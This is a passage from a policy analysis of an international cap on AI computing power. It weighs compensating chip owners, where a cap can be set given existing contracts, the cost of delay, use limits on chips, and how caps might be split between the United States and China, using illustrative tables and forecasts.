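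States created similar charges for households and businesses. In 1995, the rating agency Moody's estimated that utilities across the country might lose $135 billion, which makes this the precedent closest in size to a chip cap. Electricity customers paid most of the compensation through their bills. Some utilities later sold power plants for more than their book value, so part of the expected loss never occurred. A government compensating chip owners could avoid paying for losses that never occur by delaying the final payment until the owners had sold their equipment.

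### A buyout that pays for cost but not profit

A government that chose to compensate chip owners could cover their unrecovered costs but not the profits they had hoped to earn. In the hypothetical buyout below, a company must permanently close a campus that has run for two years.

| Item | Payment ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Servers bought two years ago for $12 billion, with a six-year life | 8.0 |
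| Building and power equipment bought two years ago for $6 billion, with a 15-year life | 5.2 |
| Servers bought for $3 billion after the government announced the cap | 0 |
| Fee to leave the power contract | 0.5 |
| Minus resale value of the older servers, building and power equipment | −2.0 |
| Total | 11.7 |

Suppose the campus's expected future income was worth $24 billion, and the newest servers sell for another $0.5 billion. The owner's full loss is $22 billion, so the buyout covers a little over half of it. The remaining $10.3 billion consists of $7.8 billion in lost profit and $2.5 billion that the company spent after the warning.

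The payment depends heavily on how long the government assumes servers last. If it used three years instead of six, the older servers would have $4 billion of unrecovered cost and the payment would fall to $7.7 billion. The government would need to set these lifetimes itself, because companies could otherwise increase their payments by changing the lifetimes in their accounts. It could also take into account what the servers had already earned. The H100 in the earlier example had paid for itself within two years, although about two thirds of its cost had not yet been depreciated.

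### Should governments pay?

Payment can make a cap easier to adopt and harder to challenge. Germany's nuclear settlement, for example, ended almost a decade of litigation. Payment also protects companies that invested under rules the government encouraged them to rely on. If a government can suddenly make a lawful investment worthless, investors may demand higher returns on other projects the government wants, such as power lines.

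However, a fund that repaid only past spending would do little for a chipmaker worried about its sales over the next decade. Compensation could also be expensive. For ten campuses like the one in the example, it would cost $117 billion, many times what Germany paid to close its nuclear plants. Much of that money would go to shareholders of some of the world's richest companies.

The government could instead raise the money from companies that benefit from the cap by auctioning permits to run chips. It could also subtract a company's gains on its open campuses from the payment for its closed ones.

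A more serious problem is that a promise of compensation encourages companies to keep building. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and there is a 50 percent chance of a cap. The data center will be worth $14 billion if there is no cap, but its parts will sell for $1 billion if there is one.

| | Value without a cap ($ billions) | Value with a cap ($ billions) | Average value ($ billions) | Expected profit ($ billions) |
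|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 14 | 1 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Government repays unrecovered cost | 14 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

The company builds only if it would be compensated. It then expects a profit of $2 billion, while taxpayers can expect to pay $4.5 billion on average. Compensation makes a bad investment good for the company because the government takes on the risk of its own policy.

A cutoff date like FERC's addresses this problem because companies that build after it do so at their own risk. But the date has to come early, and companies have to believe the government will enforce it.

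## How do existing commitments affect where a cap can be set?

Governments could set a cap high enough to spare most owners from losses, instead of compensating them. How high the cap would need to be depends on what companies have already bought or contracted to buy. Suppose the countries in an agreement have 100 units of AI computing power running, binding contracts for another 80, and plans for 120 more that are not yet under contract.

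The table compares four caps, with the cost of building one unit set to 1 and loss rates taken from the earlier one-gigawatt campus. An owner there lost 2 percent of the cost before construction. With only the shell built, the loss was 11 percent if the owner could cancel the chip order and 72 percent if it could not. Once the chips were installed, the loss was 83 percent.

| Cap | What the cap blocks | Loss | Who objects most | What the cap still achieves |
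|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Nothing yet | 0 | Companies with plans beyond 300 | Governments count and inspect chips; growth ends when current plans are complete |
| 180 | 120 planned units | About 2 | Chipmakers, construction unions, towns hoping for a project | The stock stops at 1.8 times today's level |
| 100 | Also 80 contracted units | 11 to 60 | Also companies with orders, their lenders and landlords | The stock stays where it is |
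| 80 | Also 20 running units | 28 to 77 | Also owners and users of running chips | The stock shrinks by a fifth |

All these numbers are illustrative. They leave out the profits owners hoped to earn, and they overstate the loss at 80, because owners would switch off their oldest chips first.

### Why commitments pull the cap toward 180

Lowering the cap from 300 to 180 units costs about 2, and lowering it from 180 to 100 costs between 9 and 58. Opponents of a cap above 180 are defending business they hope to win. Lenders who financed particular sites would also oppose a cap below 180, and they can put a figure on their losses.

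A list of signed contracts also gives negotiators a natural level for the cap. To set it lower, they would have to decide which contracts to break, and every company would argue for keeping its own. Maine's legislators refused to exempt one project that was under contract, and the whole bill failed.

Even if a cap spared the contracts, chipmakers would push for a cap of 300 or no cap at all. Nvidia fought the Diffusion Rule to protect future sales, and a cap of 180 would end most of the company's growth.

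A cap below 180 is still possible if buyers can get out of their contracts cheaply. If the agreement bans delivery of new chips, buyers would probably owe their suppliers nothing, and American courts would probably not make the government pay either. The buyers' loss would then be near the bottom of the range in the table, though chipmakers would lose the sales. A slump in demand would also make a lower cap easier, and an AI disaster that frightened voters might too.

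Some owners might even prefer a lower cap. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, cutting supply from 300 to 180 raises rents by 41 percent, and cutting it to 100 raises them by 108 percent. If a unit would have rented for 1 without a cap, and units on order could run under the cap of 180 but not under the cap of 100, a company with 10 units running and 2 on order would take in 16.9 under the higher cap and 20.8 under the lower one. A company with 10 running and 15 on order would take in 35.1 under the higher cap and 20.8 under the lower one, and under the lower cap it might still owe money for the 15 units it couldn't run.

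The fastest-growing companies would therefore have the most reason to resist. Anthropic and OpenAI would be even worse off. They mostly rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so they would pay the higher rents instead of collecting them.

### What a year's delay costs

If the stock doubles every year, 100 running units become 200. A freeze that starts a year later must allow twice as much hardware or force owners to switch half of it off.

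Recent growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 18 November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock doubles in just under nine months, and each month of delay adds about 8 percent to it. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly additions, as distinct from total capacity, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, compared with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that all chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

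This pace may not last. Epoch AI notes that AI capex is approaching 1 percent of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the expansion.

When the stock of chips grows this fast, accepting a cap that honors existing contracts keeps the stock smaller than holding out for a stricter deal. A stock that doubles yearly takes about ten months to grow from 100 to 180 units, and one that grows 2.6-fold takes about seven. Suppose a government could get a cap of 180 today but waits a year for a freeze on running chips. By then, the freeze would have to allow 200 or 260 units, depending on the growth rate, and companies would have signed new contracts too.

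Negotiators would also have to define "running". Companies had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 million to 16 million were in operation, because installation takes one or two quarters. Counting the rest as running could raise the cap under a freeze by more than half.

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from Kokotajlo's group, gives an idea of what an early freeze could achieve. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company. The comparison uses Kokotajlo's own assumptions and stops the growth of computing power for training and experiments at two different dates.

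| Growth in computing power stops | Automated coder arrives | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Freezing in 2027 delays superintelligence by at least about 13 years, compared with about four years for a freeze in 2029. A freeze stops new chips but leaves researchers the chips they already have, so at first it hardly slows them. By 2029 they have far more chips and are close to superintelligence.

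The result depends on how much research needs computing power. In the model, ten times as much computing for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as fast, while 100 times as much programming labor only doubles its speed. These assumptions, which come partly from interviews and surveys, imply that computing accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in research effort. If researchers can make do with fewer experiments than the model assumes, even the early freeze would gain much less time.

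### Why waiting for chips to wear out frees little room

A government could accept a high cap at first and forbid owners to replace chips that wear out. If purchases have doubled every year, though, the stock would shrink slowly at first because few chips are old. If chips last five years, the five yearly batches still running are in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16, so the oldest batch is 1/31 of the stock, or about 3 percent.

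| Year after the freeze | Share of frozen stock that retires | Share still running at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% |
| 2 | 6% | 90% |
| 3 | 13% | 77% |
| 4 | 26% | 52% |
| 5 | 52% | 0% |

If the number of chips had been growing 2.6-fold a year, only 1.4 percent of them would retire in the first year and 62 percent in the fifth. More would retire early if chips had shorter lives. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at between three and six years, and with three-year lives and yearly doubling, 14 percent would retire in the first year. However, a cap raises the rent that owners can charge for old chips, which gives them a reason to run those chips for longer.

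If all 80 contracted units arrived before the ban on replacements began, the stock would take almost four years to fall from 180 to 100. Over four years, algorithms would become 81 times as efficient at the historical rate of a threefold improvement a year. Even if the shortage of chips cut that rate to 1.5-fold, they would become five times as efficient, which outweighs the loss of almost half the hardware.

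### The rush to build before a cap

If a cap exempts existing contracts, every contract signed before it takes effect includes a right to run chips that later buyers won't have. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and would earn $35,000 after running costs, so a company has no reason to buy it. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance of a cap that would exempt the chip and raise its earnings to $60,000, its expected earnings rise to $47,500, and it orders the chip. Talk of a cap can therefore increase the number of chips that the cap has to allow.

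Chips bought before export controls tighten can remain useful long afterward. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the United States tightened its rules in 2023. They do not say whether the buyers were stockpiling.

The simplest defense against a rush to sign new contracts is a cutoff date that has already passed when governments announce it. Companies could try to backdate contracts, so inspectors would need to check the dates against payments and the supplier's records. Governments would also have to decide what counts as a commitment. Some supply agreements set a minimum and a maximum quantity, and a cap that honored the maximum could be much looser than one that honored the minimum.

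A deposit would discourage companies from claiming room under the cap for projects they are unlikely to finish. Suppose permission to run one H100-equivalent is worth $20,000 and requires a $5,000 deposit, which the company loses if it doesn't install the chip on time. A developer with a 10 percent chance of finishing would lose $2,500 on average, so it has no reason to apply. One with a 90 percent chance would gain $17,500 on average. But a deposit wouldn't stop a rich company from rushing to build sites that it intends to complete.

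A temporary ban on new orders would stop that company too, and governments could enforce it fairly easily because so few firms design advanced chips. But the ban would have to begin before the treaty exists. If the United States stopped ordering while China continued, China would enter the negotiations with a larger claim, so both countries would have to stop on the same day. If the talks took a long time, the ban would itself become a cap.

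### Ways to strand less

The MIRI draft would strand fewer chips by limiting how they are used. The five developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they also use it to serve customers. A rule against training the most advanced models would therefore directly affect less than half of the hardware.

Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15 to 20 percent of the computing power in operation. If they kept growing a third faster than the world total, a 20 percent share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. A limit on their work would then affect far more of the world's computing power.

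One way to enforce such a rule is to restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. These chips could still answer users, because text takes up little data, but they could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips must constantly exchange huge numbers of small corrections to the model. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not need to see the owner's code. Most of the other methods Scher and Thiergart examine need years of research before they could be used.

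Limits on how chips are used work best if they start early. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control inference as well as training. Use limits are supposed to protect inference, so under a late agreement governments might have to switch off chips that they could have left running under an early one.

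The chips also remain available if the agreement fails. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the term "dry tinder" for the hardware and forbidden software techniques that accumulate while an agreement holds. A single project that secretly used them could have superintelligence within a week, and each side has a reason to go first because it fears a rival might. The number of companies and countries with enough hardware to try would grow during the 2030s.

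A somewhat lower cap would do little to reduce this danger. A forbidden training run that took four days on 180 units would take nine days on 80, and neither gives other countries much time to respond. To gain months of warning, governments would need a cap far below any of the four in the table, or a way to make the chips unusable for training. The choice between 80 and 180 has more effect on how fast AI advances while countries obey the agreement.

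A phased limit starts near 180 and falls on a published schedule, perhaps in step with the retirement of old chips. Owners can plan for it, and buildings stay in use longer. But most of the reduction comes in the last two years, when different politicians may be in office and owners can lobby them to stop the reduction. A government could instead start lower and let the stock grow slowly. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant proposed tightly restricting the supply of computing power in place of Plan A's rapid construction, and guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

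Tradable permits let the most valuable chips run, whoever owns them. Suppose one company has 10 old chips that each earn 1 a year, and another has 10 new chips that would each earn 3. The cap allows only 10 chips to run, and the first company holds all the permits. Without trade, the new chips sit idle and the 30 a year they would have earned is lost. If the first company can sell its permits for 2 a year each, it switches off its old chips and earns 20 instead of 10, while the second keeps 10 after paying for the permits. The lost income falls from 30 to the 10 a year that the old chips would have earned.

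However, the highest bidder for a permit might be the company training the most dangerous model. Trading could also concentrate computing power further. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to let its companies sell permits to the other side.

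Reusing sites for ordinary servers, factories or power storage recovers some of the money spent on buildings and grid connections, though remote, specialized campuses are hard to reuse. Keeping a site's power and cooling preserves its value to the owner, but the site could then take AI chips again within months if the agreement collapsed, so inspectors would have reason to monitor it.

Several of these measures require governments to rearrange private property. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a president cannot simply reorganize the country's data centers, because private companies own them, Congress controls legislation and courts hear property claims. Lawsuits could delay a phased limit or a plan to move chips, and the number of chips would keep growing in the meantime.

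### American and Chinese limits

Equal national caps would strand mostly American hardware. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American advantage over China at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, about twice the ratio implied by the 2025 estimates quoted earlier. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

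In the illustration below, the United States has 100 units running and 80 under contract, while China has 10 running and 10 under contract.

| Rule | United States may run | China may run | US units blocked (running and contracted) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal caps of 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 1 to 1 |
| Each country keeps its running and contracted chips | 180 | 20 | 0 | 9 to 1 |
| Same, but China's cap rises over five years | 180 | 60 | 0 | 3 to 1 |

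Equal caps would make American companies switch off 40 running units and abandon all their orders, while China could triple its planned total. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China would welcome this, since it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. American politicians would find it much harder to accept. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to allow chip exports only while the United States has at least ten times as much computing power as China.

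A proportional cap would spare American investors and put something close to Moolenaar's ratio into a treaty. China might refuse to sign because it would be giving up its chance of catching up. Most of the existing commitments are American, so pressure to honor them is also pressure for terms that favor the United States.

Letting China's cap rise would strand no investment in either country, but it would raise the world's total from 200 units to 240. American negotiators would also be helping a rival narrow the gap. Under Plan A, people everywhere could use the AI systems trained in the audited sites. China might accept a smaller share of the chips if it could count on that access, but it would have to trust the United States not to cut off access.

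The two governments would also have to agree on how many chips China has. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. China has a reason to hide chips from inspectors, but a proportional cap would also give it a reason to claim more than it owns.

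American export policy could change the ratio of American to Chinese chips before negotiations begin. Under rules issued in January 2026, Chinese customers may buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers do, possibly as many as 2 million. If the United States had 15 million H100-equivalents and China had 1.5 million, and each H200 counted as one H100-equivalent, sales of 2 million would cut the American advantage from 10 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

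### Should one country act first?

The United States could stop its own commitments from growing by banning new data centers before China agrees to anything. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, opposes this. Leahy and Alfour argue in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that such a ban would weaken the United States without stopping superintelligence. Companies could build in the United Arab Emirates or China instead, or spend the money on better algorithms and run them in their existing data centers. Leahy and Alfour cite the early language model GPT-2, which may have originally cost about $43,000 to train. An equivalent now costs about $73 to train.

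They also call the ban unilateral disarmament, because armies, scientists and programmers all use the same computing power. They recommend agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so no government has to rely on others to follow its example.

Their argument about relocation is strong, since the hyperscalers already build worldwide. Their argument about algorithms is weaker because, in the AI Futures Model, finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power, so a freeze slows that work too. The GPT-2 comparison also covers a period when researchers had more chips to experiment with every year.

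Under a conditional agreement, commitments could keep growing until enough countries joined. If that took two years, a stock of chips that doubled every year would have quadrupled, and everyone would have had plenty of notice. The agreement could avoid this by fixing the cutoff date when the first countries sign, even though the cap would start later. A company that kept building in the meantime would know that its new chips might not count.

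### Before or after a crash

The argument for setting a cap early is that the more investors spend, the more reason they have to resist one. An opposing view is that the market will solve this problem, because if the AI boom ended in a crash, investors would write off much of their spending and a cap could then take away only what was left. If a chip bought for $40,000 would sell for $8,000 after a crash, a cap could cost its owner at most $8,000. Lenders would already have taken their losses, and companies might have canceled many of their orders.

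Both views are partly right. Resistance to a cap doesn't rise evenly with spending, because chips lose value every year and some owners of chips already in use would profit from a cap. A crash would also remove one of the main objections, since companies that expected little demand would not fight for permission to expand.

But the value at stake could grow faster than a crash would shrink it. If investment doubles every year, a crash two years and four months from now that wipes out 80 percent of its value would leave as much value at stake as there is today. It would also leave five times as many working chips. Buyers who had paid a fifth of the original price could run them profitably and would have their own reasons to oppose a cap.

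A slump also might not make governments more willing to act. Voters worried about their jobs and pensions might want help for the industry instead of new limits, and falling share prices could convince politicians that AI was less powerful than they had feared. The slump might also come after the danger, or never. Instead of waiting for one, governments could fix a cutoff date and begin counting chips now, then use any slump to negotiate a lower cap while much of the hardware was idle.
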